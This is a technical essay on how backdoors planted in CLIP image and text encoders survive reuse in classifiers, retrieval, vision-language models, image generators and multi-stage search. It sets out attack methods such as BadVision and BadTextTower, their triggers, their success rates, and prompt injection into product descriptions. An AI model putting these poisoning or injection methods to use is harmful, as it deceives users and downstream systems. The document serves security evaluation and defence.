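Suppose an adopter wants to sort photographs of dogs and cats. They run labelled pictures, none of which contains the trigger, through the frozen encoder and train a linear classifier on the embeddings. In this invented example, the classifier learns to label a picture "cat" if the first entry of its embedding is larger than the second, and "dog" otherwise. The dog photograph from the earlier example has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so the classifier labels it "dog". With the patch in its corner, the photograph has the embedding (0.96, 0.28), and the classifier labels it "cat".

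The classifier was trained on clean, correctly labelled data, and it correctly learned that genuine cats have embeddings in that region. More clean data would therefore not help. The attacker does not need to know anything about the classifier, as long as the embeddings of patched pictures are close enough to those of genuine pictures of the target.

For a linear classifier, "close enough" has an exact meaning. Let $z^{*}$ be the embedding of a genuine picture of the target $y^{*}$, and let the classifier give class k the score $w_k\cdot z+b_k$ for an embedding z. A patched picture is certain to go to the target if

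$$\lVert f_V(x\oplus\delta)-z^{*}\rVert<\min_{k\ne y^{*}}\frac{(w_{y^{*}}-w_k)\cdot z^{*}+b_{y^{*}}-b_k}{\lVert w_{y^{*}}-w_k\rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the genuine picture to the nearest boundary with another class. If a genuine cat has the embedding (0.98, 0.20), it lies 0.55 from the boundary, and the patched dog lies 0.08 from the cat. The patched dog could be several times farther from the cat and still be classified as one.

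A classifier with no class for the backdoor's target must still give patched pictures some label. If the encoder maps them all to nearly the same point, nearly all of them will get the same label. An aeroplane backdoor could therefore make a cat-and-dog classifier label every patched dog as a cat. Target success is not applicable to that classifier, and the attacker cannot choose the label in advance, but anyone with the patch can still make it misclassify pictures.

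### Three attacks on a frozen encoder

In the DIFE audit, Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier on each poisoned checkpoint's image embeddings and counted how often it labeled patched images "airplane". The table compares the results with those from two other uses of the same checkpoints.

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on frozen image features | Image–text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
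| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |

Replacing the captions with a trained classifier reduced the attack's success by at most 0.0002. However, both classification tests use the same ten CIFAR-10 classes and the same target, so they show that the backdoor still works with a new classifier but not whether it works on a new task. With only ten classes, each class also covers a large region of the embedding space, which makes the target easy to hit.

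The backdoor does not always work after the encoder is reused. An older attack that Liang and colleagues tested for comparison succeeded in zero-shot classification but almost never on a linear probe. One likely reason is that zero-shot classification only requires a patched picture to match the target's caption better than the other captions. The picture's embedding can do that without being near those of real photographs of the target, so a classifier trained on photographs may assign the picture to another class. Liang and colleagues' own attack, BadCLIP, also pulls the embeddings of patched pictures towards those of real photographs of the target, which should make this failure less likely.

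Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP also scores 1.0000 in the frozen-feature column, but that score is misleading for someone who reuses only the image encoder. The attack leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, and the score appears to come from its native test, in which the attacker's prompt network is still in place. With the image trigger alone, target success was 0.0998, which is chance level.

### The retrieval score of 0.0001

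Xiang and colleagues conclude from the last column that a high score in classification does not carry over to searches with typed queries. They may be right, but the figure of 0.0001 is weak evidence because they do not say what contained the trigger.

An image patch could reach a search engine in a picture added to the searched collection, but not through a typed query. The interface card for this test allows "an image or text trigger", and the results give a single value with no reference. In the paper's separate searches on COCO, only the words of the query change, and the paper mentions no patched pictures in the collection. If the 0.0001 comes from a similar test, the patch was never present and the cell should read "not applicable" under DIFE's own rules. If it comes from patched pictures, the paper doesn't report how many there were or which queries should have found them.

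The reported score of 0.0001 does not settle the question, because its meaning depends on the metric. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures. If the evaluator searched all of them for a single target picture, random ordering would give 0.0001 for H@1 and about 0.0010 for MRR. The reported score would then mean chance performance if it is H@1, or a target near the very bottom of the list if it is MRR. An adopter whose collection accepts outside pictures should treat the question as untested by DIFE.

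### Pictures planted in the collection

Planting a picture is probably an easier way to attack a search engine than using a text trigger, which works only if it gets into somebody's query. Anyone can upload a photograph to a marketplace or a shared archive. The system computes the picture's embedding once, when it indexes the picture, and any user who then makes an ordinary query about the target might see it.

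A high ASR in classification does not guarantee that this works, because the patched picture faces different competition. To count as a success in zero-shot classification, it must match the target caption $t^{*}$ better than it matches any other caption t:

$$s(x\oplus\delta,t^{*})>s(x\oplus\delta,t)$$

To come first in a search for the target, it must match that caption better than every other picture $x'$ in the collection does:

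$$s(x\oplus\delta,t^{*})>s(x',t^{*})$$

In the running example, the caption "a photo of a cat" has the embedding (1, 0). Its cosine with the patched dog is 0.96, up from 0.6 without the patch, and its cosine with the genuine cat is 0.98. CLIP therefore classifies the patched dog as a cat, but a search for cats still puts the genuine cat first. The patched dog would probably be the top result in a collection with no cats, but it might never reach the first page in one with thousands of good cat photographs.

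A planted picture's rank should also depend on the design of the attack. BadEncoder gives patched pictures nearly the same embedding as a reference photograph, so a planted picture should rank about where that photograph would. Liang and colleagues describe their infected model as giving triggered images embeddings that match the wrong text. A picture that matches the text directly could rank above genuine photographs, which were never optimised to match it. These are predictions based on how the attacks work, and they would need testing.

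*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes an attack that hides executable code in a model's shared files. When the trigger appears, the code shifts the model's internal representations. The paper reports that this distorted retrieval rankings, as well as image classification and answers to questions about pictures. The three attacks in the table alter weights instead of code, so their effect on rankings could be much weaker or stronger.

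A planted-picture test needs its own card.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One poisoned CLIP model, weights frozen |
| Output read | Image–text score |
| Trigger's way in | A patched picture that an outsider adds to the collection |
| Target event | The planted picture appears in the first K results |
| Population | Ordinary queries about the target, and a collection with a stated number of genuine target pictures |
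| Reference condition | The same picture without the patch, in the same collection |
| Metric | Change in hit rate at K and in mean reciprocal rank |
| Not applicable if | Outsiders cannot add pictures |

The card should include the number of genuine target pictures because it largely determines how hard the test is. An evaluator who reports only one collection size could get almost any result. Running the same comparison on a clean model would also show whether the patch raises the picture's rank without a backdoor.

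Some search engines take a picture as the query and compare its embedding with those of other pictures, without using the text encoder. None of DIFE's seven cards covers this use. The geometry is the same as for the classifier, so a patched query should bring up pictures of the target, and a planted picture should turn up when somebody searches with a genuine picture of the target.

### Vision-language models read detailed features

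A vision-language model answers typed questions about pictures. It usually consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a small adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Two open examples are LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4, which uses an EVA encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that the developers of both models kept the encoder frozen throughout training.

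A survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), states that a single compromised encoder spreads its backdoor to "all downstream tasks". Vision-language models are a good test of that claim because they use the vectors the encoder computes for each small square of a picture, while classifiers use a summary embedding. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes how the model joins this sequence of vectors to those for the user's words and passes them all to the language model. Liu and Zhang compare the summary embedding, which may have 512 entries, with detailed features that can have more than 40,000.

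They tested whether two poisoning attacks, contrastive poisoning and Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, could control these features. They chose one target picture, added the trigger to 4,000 other pictures and measured the average cosine between the features of the triggered pictures and those of the target. With one CLIP encoder and pictures from COCO, the cosine was 0.120 for the clean encoder, 0.126 after contrastive poisoning and 0.127 after BadCLIP. With a second encoder, the figures were 0.232, 0.265 and 0.244. Both attacks work well in classification, but they barely moved the detailed features towards the target.

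Liu and Zhang give two reasons. First, CLIP's training compares pictures with captions only through the short summary embedding, which drops most of a picture's detail. Second, poisoning links the trigger to a label without giving the attacker control over the exact features that result.

However, the test puts the poisoning attacks at rather a disadvantage, because they were designed to make pictures look like a class, such as bananas, and Liu and Zhang measured resemblance to one particular picture. The test also compares only features, so it does not show what LLaVA would say about a patched picture. A model might still mention a banana even if the features did not match the chosen photograph. The result rules out detailed control over the image features the model receives, but the attacks might still affect its answers.

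### BadVision, an attack aimed at the detailed features

Liu and Zhang then built BadVision, an attack for this purpose. Its trigger is noise too faint to notice. The attacker first optimises this noise so that adding it to a picture moves the picture's features towards those of the target picture. The attacker then trains the encoder to give any picture with the noise the target's detailed features, while still giving clean pictures their normal features. The attacker doesn't change the adapter or the language model.

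They asked the vision-language model for a caption and counted the attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main content of the target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The table shows their results on COCO pictures for several attacks, including a version of BadEncoder that they adapted to the task. "Noise alone" is optimised noise applied to a clean encoder.

| Model | Attack | Cosine with target | Success rate |
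|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP encoder) | None | 0.286 | not reported |
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP encoder) | Noise alone | 0.548 | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP encoder) | BadEncoder | 0.588 | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP encoder) | BadVision | 0.850 | 100% |
| MiniGPT-4 (EVA encoder) | None | 0.506 | not reported |
| MiniGPT-4 (EVA encoder) | Noise alone | 0.542 | 3% |
| MiniGPT-4 (EVA encoder) | BadEncoder | 0.722 | 99% |
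| MiniGPT-4 (EVA encoder) | BadVision | 0.759 | 99% |

BadVision succeeded on 98% to 100% of pictures in all five collections that Liu and Zhang tried. The backdoored encoder also worked without further training in the larger, 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, where the attack succeeded 100% of the time. This is direct evidence that one altered encoder can compromise several systems, although the two versions of LLaVA are closely related.

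The harm extends beyond captions. In one example, a driver asks whether they can keep their speed. The clean model answers that they must slow down because cars ahead have stopped at a red light. The backdoored model describes a tree-lined road and tells them to carry on. Across eight benchmarks, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6%. The model still answered nearly 35% of questions correctly on two question-answering sets, but more than a third of those questions were yes/no. It scored 54% on these, which is close to guessing, and 14.73% on open-ended questions.

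BadEncoder's 2% in LLaVA should not reassure adopters, because it reflects one failed attempt on one encoder and does not show that vision-language models resist the attack. The attack damaged the encoder so badly that LLaVA performed poorly even on clean pictures. The average cosine between the altered and original features of clean COCO pictures was only 0.550, compared with 0.952 for BadVision. Liu and Zhang suspect that this CLIP encoder had too little capacity to learn the backdoor and keep its normal function. In MiniGPT-4, the same attack reached 99% and did far less damage.

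The table also shows why an evaluator should measure more than features. In LLaVA, BadEncoder brought pictures closer to the target than noise alone did, yet it succeeded much less often. Cosine similarities are also hard to compare between encoders, since even unaltered pictures scored 0.506 in EVA. The evaluator needs the system's answers and the clean model's answers to the same inputs. The clean model's answers matter here because noise alone made LLaVA describe the target in 53% of cases on VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people.

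Later tests of BadVision gave mixed results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, backdoored only the CLIP encoder and measured 96.88% success, against a false-alarm rate of 2.73% for a clean model. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, measured only 52.7% success. The trigger may explain the gap, because *BackdoorVLM* used one standard image trigger for every attack it compared, whereas BadVision normally optimises its own. When Liu and Zhang removed that optimisation from their attack, the cosine similarity with the target fell from 0.851 to 0.658.

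### An attack without a target

Liu and Zhang also built an untargeted version, which pushes the features of triggered pictures away from their normal values but not toward a specific target. They measured the damage to captions with CIDEr, which scores agreement with human-written captions. On clean pictures from COCO, LLaVA scored 91.2 with the clean encoder and 95.6 with the backdoored one. With the trigger added, the backdoored encoder's score fell to 2.4.

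LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, fell from 78.5% to 0.5%. Guessing on the yes/no questions would have scored far higher, so LLaVA was evidently no longer giving answers in the expected form.

This attack has no chosen target, so an evaluator who counted only captions that mention one would miss it. For a system that makes decisions from pictures, the card should include the loss of accuracy under the trigger as a second target event.

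### The layer that a system reads

"Reuses the image encoder" is thus too coarse a description to predict exposure. A classifier on the summary embedding and a vision-language model can use the same frozen file and still read different numbers from it. They may also read from different depths. An encoder of this type consists of a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which move information between parts of the picture, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each part separately. Each layer adds its results to those of the layers before it. Leaving out the starting values and the final rescaling, the output after layer L is

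$$z_L=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h}a_{l,h}+m_l\right)$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of attention head h in layer l, and $m_l$ is that of the layer's MLP. A system that reads an earlier layer receives a shorter sum, without anything that the later layers add.

*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) broke image representations down in this way to see where backdoors act. The affected attention heads were concentrated in the last layer, while the affected MLPs were spread over several late layers. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, and triggers spread across the whole picture mainly affected MLPs.

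If this holds generally, a system that reads the second-to-last layer, as LLaVA-1.5 does by default, would escape much of the effect of a patch backdoor, but less of the effect of one whose trigger covers the whole picture. This could explain why the two poisoning attacks had a weak effect on detailed features, though Liu and Zhang did not test that explanation. BadVision avoids this limitation because its attacker trains the detailed features directly.

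For each reused encoder, the "output read" field should therefore name the layer and state whether the system reads the summary embedding or the vectors for the individual squares. An adopter can usually find both in the system's configuration. A test on the summary embedding does not cover a system that reads the vectors for the squares, and a developer who changes the layer should repeat the test.

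### Image triggers that act through other components

An image trigger can also work in a vision-language model whose image encoder is clean. *BackdoorVLM* compared attacks that used the same image trigger but trained different parts of the model. In each attack, 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The table gives the success rates.

| Attacker's aim | Image encoder trained | Language model trained | Whole model trained |
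|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Add the attacker's text to the answer | 86.8% | 91.6% | 100.0% |
| Follow harmful requests | 97.1% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Replace one concept with another | 41.4% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| Describe the attacker's chosen picture | 85.6% | 45.7% | 98.4% |

The most dangerous component depends on the attacker's aim. The image encoder was the better target for replacing the whole picture, and the language model was better for swapping a single concept. In these experiments the attacker trained the encoder as part of the complete model, so the encoder may have learned to steer that particular language model. The 99.8% result for refusals therefore does not show that the encoder would cause refusals in another system.

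Yang and colleagues studied attackers who alter only the adapter. They argue that this is realistic because anyone could detect changes to the encoder or the language model by comparing them with the published weights. In their attack on LLaVA-1.5, an ordinary patch produced the attacker's sentence in 99.41% of captions, even though the image encoder was unchanged.

The backdoor can also start as a text backdoor. *Under the Skin* considers a vision-language model built from a clean image encoder and a language model that already responds to a text trigger. Without changing any weights, the attacker works backwards through the image encoder to find a picture whose vectors resemble those of the text trigger. The picture then activates the backdoor. Testing the image encoder alone would reveal nothing wrong, so an evaluator also has to send triggered pictures through the complete system.

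## Reusing the text encoder

Search engines, rerankers and image generators run CLIP's text encoder on text from users. A text trigger therefore has to get into somebody's query or prompt, but the attacker doesn't need to type it. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) suggest in *Rickrolling the Artist* that an attacker could spread prompts that already contain the trigger, or offer a tool that adds it when rewriting users' prompts. Many of their triggers are letters from other alphabets that look the same as ordinary ones, so users are unlikely to notice them.

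The trigger has an effect only if the text encoder reacts to it, and an attacker who poisoned the training captions can't assume that it will.

### What poisoned captions teach a model

Suppose an attacker adds a false training pair that matches a photograph of a boat with a caption about a cat, and ends the caption with a trigger word. Training has to raise the score of this pair, but the attacker gains control over new queries only if the model learns to move any text containing the trigger word towards photographs of boats. The model might instead move this one photograph towards captions about cats, or move captions about cats towards photographs of boats.

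ToxicTextCLIP adds a trigger to captions on many different subjects and pairs them all with photographs of boats. The trigger is the main thing these captions have in common, so the easiest way for the model to learn the pairs is to associate the trigger with boats. Yao and colleagues' other attack, which has no trigger, gives one particular photograph several captions about a different class. The model can learn those pairs by changing the photograph's embedding, without changing how it treats any word. Both attacks poison captions, so knowing that captions were poisoned is not enough to tell whether the text encoder will react to a trigger.

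A triggered query isolates that reaction. Let $\hat u(t)$ and $\hat v(x)$ be the text and image embeddings, scaled to length 1. Adding the trigger τ to a query t changes the score of picture x by

$$s(x,t\oplus\tau)-s(x,t)=\gamma\,\hat v(x)\cdot\left[\hat u(t\oplus\tau)-\hat u(t)\right]$$

The trigger doesn't change the picture's embedding, so the whole change in score comes from the text. In the running example, the trigger moves the cat caption to (0.6, 0.8). This raises the dog photograph's score from 6.0 to 10 and lowers the score of a real cat photograph at (0.98, 0.20) from 9.8 to about 7.5, so a search for cats with the trigger ranks the dog first.

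### Eight variants of ToxicTextCLIP

Xiang and colleagues tested whether ToxicTextCLIP produces such a reaction. They trained eight variants, varying the amount of poison, the training length and how the attacker chooses captions. For each, they measured the native hit rate at 5 on CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures. They then measured how the trigger changed the target's position in two ranking tests, text reranking and one they call retrieval promotion.

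| Variant | Native H@5 | Reranking, change in H@1 | Retrieval promotion, change in H@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.075 | −0.025 | −0.105 |
| More poison | 0.090 | 0.000 | −0.100 |
| Still more poison | 0.085 | −0.055 | −0.160 |
| Longer training | 0.075 | −0.085 | −0.420 |
| More poison, longer training | 0.215 | −0.050 | −0.125 |
| The same, larger pool of captions | 0.025 | −0.010 | −0.070 |
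| The same, captions chosen by text score | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, captions chosen by keyword | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The best variant raised the native score from 0.075 to 0.215, but its reranking result fell from −0.025 to −0.050. No variant promoted the target in either ranking test. Xiang and colleagues conclude that "text entry does not imply textual-encoder control".

The reranking column is poor evidence for this because of the ceiling described earlier. The baseline's target already came first for 98.5% of queries without the trigger. Three variants show no change in H@1 or mean reciprocal rank, as would happen if the target already came first in every list. The step from −0.025 to −0.050 is also tiny. Every rate in the column is a multiple of 0.005, which suggests 200 queries, and if so the two variants differ by five queries.

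Retrieval promotion must also have started high, at least for the variant with longer training, because it could fall by 0.420 only if the target had come first for at least 42% of queries. Xiang and colleagues call ToxicTextCLIP "weak", which is hard to reconcile with that fall. The trigger changed only the text embedding, so the encoder was evidently reacting to it, though the effect was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. An unfamiliar word might disturb a clean encoder just as much, but the paper does not report that comparison.

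A search of COCO pictures supports the paper's conclusion somewhat better, because the baseline's trigger moved no additional target into first place. But that test covered only the baseline, whose native score was already very low.

### The original attack and the reproduction

Yao and colleagues reported far higher scores for the original attack.

| | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained network | OpenAI's finished weights |
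| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| Share of training pairs poisoned | 0.01% (word trigger) | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Native test | Text search on COCO | Text search on CC3M |
| H@5 without an attack | 2.64% | Not reported |
| H@5 with the trigger | 98.87% (word), 99.81% (sentence) | 7.5%, or 21.5% in the best variant |

The reproduction used at least ten times the original share of poisoned data, so too little poison does not explain its failure. In the original experiments, 50 to 75 poisoned captions among a million pairs were enough to raise H@5 above 80%. Even a crude version of the attack, which added the trigger word to randomly chosen captions, ranked a target first for 72.13% of queries.

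The starting point is a more likely cause. An untrained network learns the trigger along with everything else, whereas OpenAI's CLIP already has learned embeddings for most text, which may be harder to change. The test collections also differ, and neither paper separates these factors. Xiang and colleagues require a checkpoint to show its expected native behaviour before they include it in their audit. A hit rate of 7.5% hardly meets that standard, particularly with no clean figure for comparison.

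The original result also bears on their conclusion. Yao and colleagues' native test was itself a text search over unaltered pictures, with the trigger only in the query. A target picture ranked first for 98.68% of queries with the sentence trigger, compared with 0.38% for a clean model. The backdoored model also classified 34.67% of ordinary pictures correctly, slightly more than the clean model. A model that ranked boats first for every query could match the search result but would classify ordinary pictures badly, so the text encoder must have been reacting to the trigger.

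Caption poisoning can thus give an attacker control of the text encoder, but does not always do so. The DIFE result does not show that text-driven systems are safe from poisoned captions. It is still unknown whether the original encoder would keep its backdoor in another system. A CLIP model trained from scratch has its own embedding space, so its text encoder works only with its own image encoder or with a system trained to use its embeddings.

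### BadTextTower

Xiang and colleagues then built a backdoor directly into the text encoder, an attack they call BadTextTower. The attacker starts from OpenAI's CLIP, alters only the text encoder, and publishes the result. On a picture $x^{+}$ of the target, an aeroplane, the altered model's scores should satisfy

$$\tilde s(x^{+},t_{\text{car}}\oplus\tau)\approx\tilde s(x^{+},t_{\text{aeroplane}})\gg\tilde s(x^{+},t_{\text{car}})$$

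A car caption with the trigger therefore matches pictures as an aeroplane caption would. The attacker also trains the encoder to keep ordinary captions close to their old embeddings and to keep triggered captions from matching pictures of other things. Without this second constraint, a triggered caption could match every picture, which would make the backdoor easier to spot.

The main measure is the query hijack rate, the share of target pictures for which the triggered caption scores higher than the correct one. BadTextTower reached 0.991, so the triggered car caption scored higher than "a photo of an airplane" on about 991 of the 1,000 aeroplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. With a clean text encoder, the rate was 0.001.

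In targeted retrieval, the triggered query always returned an aeroplane first (a hit rate of 1.000). In reranking with fixed lists, the aeroplane came first for 3.5% of queries without the trigger and for all of them with it. Accuracy on clean pictures was 97.97%.

These tests use one template sentence for each class, the same one the attacker trained on, so the hijack rate covers many pictures but very few distinct queries. Xiang and colleagues repeated the attack with three source classes and two trigger words, always with aeroplanes as the target, and the rate stayed between 0.991 and 0.994. The high rate is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of word, but the tests do not cover the varied queries that real users write.

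They also repeated the training with different parts of CLIP open to change.

| Part altered | Query hijack rate | Targeted retrieval, H@1 | Reranking, gain in H@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder (BadTextTower) | 0.991 | 1.000 | +0.965 |
| A few text components | 0.983 | 1.000 | +0.745 |
| Both encoders | 0.996 | 1.000 | +0.990 |
| Image encoder only | 0.991 | 1.000 | +0.215 |

In the bottom row, which pairs a clean text encoder with an altered image encoder, the query hijack rate was just as high as for BadTextTower. Training had presumably moved aeroplane pictures towards the triggered caption, whereas BadTextTower moves the caption towards the pictures, and both changes raise the rate. A high rate therefore shows that a triggered caption wins, but an evaluator needs another test to find out which encoder is responsible.

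Reranking appears to separate the two cases, since the gain was only 0.215 when the attacker altered the image encoder. But the paper gives the starting value only for BadTextTower. If the altered image encoder already ranked aeroplanes near the top for ordinary car queries, the trigger could not have raised them much further.

Xiang and colleagues also report an "image-only exposure", the rate at which a classifier on image embeddings gives the target label. It is 0.0017 for BadTextTower and 0.0971 for ToxicTextCLIP. The two rates evidently count different images, although the paper compares them as though ToxicTextCLIP were more exposed. The 0.0971 is the chance level for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, including real aeroplanes. A rate of 0.0017 is possible only if the count excludes real aeroplanes, and it is then about what ordinary mistakes would produce.

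BadTextTower has no image trigger, so the main DIFE results correctly mark this test as not applicable. Comparing the image encoder's output with the clean encoder's gives better evidence. The largest difference was about 0.0000002, which is rounding error, so an adopter who keeps only this image encoder effectively has a clean one.

### Text encoders in image generators

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion reuses only the text encoder from CLIP. The encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. A second network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by these vectors, until a picture remains.

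Struppek and colleagues backdoored the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without changing the rest of the system. They trained a copy of the encoder to treat any prompt containing the trigger as if it were a prompt chosen by the attacker, such as one describing a soldier at war. They also trained the copy to match the original encoder on all other prompts. A second version of the attack keeps the user's subject and adds an attribute, such as a black-and-white style.

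They used a clean CLIP model to compare each generated picture with the attacker's prompt, and multiplied the cosine similarity by 100. They did not report an attack success rate because they thought a picture's success depended too much on its quality to be captured by a single rate.

| Pictures compared with the attacker's prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Backdoored encoder, user's prompt with the trigger | 30.79 |
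| Clean encoder, attacker's prompt typed in directly | 30.31 |
| Control encoder trained without the backdoor, user's prompt with the trigger | 15.69 |

The triggered pictures matched the attacker's prompt about as well as pictures generated directly from that prompt. The control encoder rules out the unusual letter and the extra training as causes of this effect. The backdoor was also hard to see in normal use. On ordinary captions, the backdoored encoder's embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the clean encoder's. When paired with CLIP's clean image encoder, the backdoored encoder classified 69.24% of a set of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 69.82% for the clean text encoder.

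Struppek and colleagues then put a poisoned encoder, unmodified, into a different kind of system. This was CLIP Retrieval, a tool that searches LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web pictures. The encoder held 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger and target prompt. They entered a query about a boat on a lake 32 times, replacing one letter with a different trigger each time. The search returned pictures close to the attacker's target prompts.

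That outcome was not guaranteed, since the generator uses the whole sequence of vectors and the search tool uses a single summary embedding. The experiment shows that a backdoor in a text encoder can work through both, but not how often it does, because the test used one query and the paper shows example results without a success rate.

It also came four years before DIFE. Xiang and colleagues say BadTextTower fills a gap in research on text encoders that carry a backdoor into other uses, but they do not cite the earlier work. BadTextTower mainly adds measurements, with success rates and reference values for several interfaces.

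The poisoned file works only in systems built around the same encoder. *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) lists the text encoders of the main image generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 use a different one, and the later SDXL uses the CLIP ViT-L encoder together with a second encoder. A search engine that uses the poisoned file needs picture embeddings from the matching image encoder.

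Yao and colleagues tried their caption-poisoned model with CLIPDraw, a program that produces drawings with CLIP's guidance. They asked for a cat and added the sentence trigger. Compared with the labels "cat" and "boat", the backdoored model's drawing matched "boat" with a probability of 100%, while the clean model's matched "cat" with 86.41%. The test is weak evidence about generators that reuse only the text encoder, because it covers a single prompt and CLIPDraw adjusts its drawing with the image–text score.

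### Harm to prompts without the trigger

An average cosine of 0.98 on ordinary captions can hide serious damage to a few of them. Chen and Zhu, who found that prompts for black-and-white pictures could produce colour ones, explain why the harm falls near the target. Let d(x) be the drift of prompt x, meaning its backdoored embedding minus its clean one. For a prompt that differs from the target prompt c by a small amount h,

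$$d(c+h)\approx d(c)+M\,h$$

The matrix M describes how quickly the drift changes as one moves away from the target. The first term is small because the attacker needs the target's own embedding to stay nearly unchanged. But training also moves the embeddings of triggered prompts on every subject into the area around the target, and the encoder has to distort that area to fit them in. This can make the second term large, so that the embeddings of prompts close to the target move even though those prompts contain no trigger.

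Chen and Zhu checked this by measuring how much the drift varied among neighbouring prompts. It varied more around prompts for the target style than around neutral ones, and mostly along a few directions. When the target was a blurry style, related prompts drifted 3.17 times as far as neutral ones on average. Standard test prompts rarely come this close to the target. An evaluator who knows the target can write prompts around it, but one who does not would have to try many styles and subjects.

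### Generators with several text encoders

Newer generators combine several text encoders, which makes the effect of one poisoned file harder to predict. Stable Diffusion 3 has three, two from CLIP models and one from T5, a language model. FLUX has two and HiDream-I1 has four. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests this effect on Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers backdoored each encoder separately, then ran the generator with all seven possible combinations of poisoned encoders, leaving the rest clean.

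Chen and colleagues tried four aims: replacing the whole picture, changing its style, swapping one object for another, and changing what the subjects are doing. The smallest set of encoders they could poison and still match the effect of poisoning all three depended on the aim. An adopter who installs one untrusted encoder beside two trusted ones therefore can't rely on a test of that encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it was the only encoder, because the clean encoders might or might not weaken the backdoor. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier attack, TWIST, turned a dog into a cat in FLUX by altering just one of the two encoders.

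The attacker doesn't have to change the encoder's original weights either. Chen and colleagues also planted their backdoors with adapters, small sets of added weights that amount to less than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters. If the adapter came as a separate file, an adopter who compared the encoder file with the published original would find no difference, so the check needs to cover everything the generator loads.

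A card for this interface, which DIFE lacks, could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One poisoned text encoder, with any adapter, in a named generator whose other parts are clean |
| Output read | The sequence of text vectors |
| Trigger's way in | The prompt, including copied prompts and rewriting tools |
| Target event | The picture shows the attacker's subject or style |
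| Population | Prompts unrelated to the target, each with a fixed starting noise |
| Reference condition | The same prompts and noise without the trigger, and both versions with the clean encoder |
| Metric | Change in the share of pictures that show the target |
| Reported separately | Drift on prompts near the target that contain no trigger |
| Not applicable if | No outside text, copied or rewritten, can reach the prompt |

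Fixing the starting noise matters because a generator produces a different picture from each noise pattern, even with the same prompt. The evaluator also needs an independent way to score the pictures, such as human raters or a clean CLIP model, because a poisoned CLIP could score them wrongly. Chen and Zhu warn that CLIP scores are not comparable across prompts and can miss errors in how a picture combines its parts. They therefore compare the clean and backdoored generators on each prompt and set no single pass mark.

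## Using the model to search, rerank and select

A large search system often makes several decisions in a row. It first retrieves a short list of items from the whole collection, then a reranker reorders the list, and in some systems a selector picks a single item. CLIP can do all three jobs with its image–text score, and language models do them for text.

The later stages can promote only what the search step passes on, but they can also correct its ranking. If a poisoned search step returns an aeroplane for a car query, a clean reranker built on a different model will not react to the trigger and will probably move the aeroplane to the bottom of the list. A later stage can also amplify a small effect. In a system that shows three results, a trigger that lifts a target from 900th place to 8th has no visible effect on its own, but a poisoned reranker that reorders the top ten can then move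 the target into the top three.

### Multiplying the stages

Let A be the event that the search step puts the target on the short list, and B the event that the reranker then puts it first. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the reranker's success rate on the lists that the search step passed to it with the target included. If the search step lists the target for 60% of triggered queries and the reranker puts it first in half of those lists, the attack succeeds for 30% of queries.

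Evaluators often have a different figure for the second stage, namely the reranker's success rate on lists they prepared themselves, with a target in each one. Multiplying by that rate assumes that the two stages succeed independently. Suppose that out of 100 queries the search step succeeds on 60 and the reranker, given prepared lists, succeeds on 50. The product predicts 30 successes. If the reranker's 50 successes all fall among the 60, the true figure is 50. If they overlap as little as possible, it is 10. For two separately measured rates a and b, the limits are

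$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\;P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

Even these limits assume that the reranker does as well on real lists as on prepared ones. Real lists may contain stronger competitors.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of such a system. They tested seven attacks that hide text in a product description to make a shopping assistant recommend the product. These attacks are prompt injections, not backdoors, because they work on unmodified models, but the altered description has to pass through the same stages. The retriever finds ten products, a reranker keeps five, and a language model recommends three. They ran the system normally and then with retrieval fixed so that the altered product was always among the ten. The table shows results for two of the attacks with a retriever that compares embeddings.

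| | Instruction override | CORE-reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altered product reaches the list of ten | 68.0% | 98.5% |
| Recommended, when always on the list | 46.0% | 54.5% |
| The two rates multiplied | 31.3% | 53.7% |
| Recommended, with normal retrieval | 17.5% | 59.0% |

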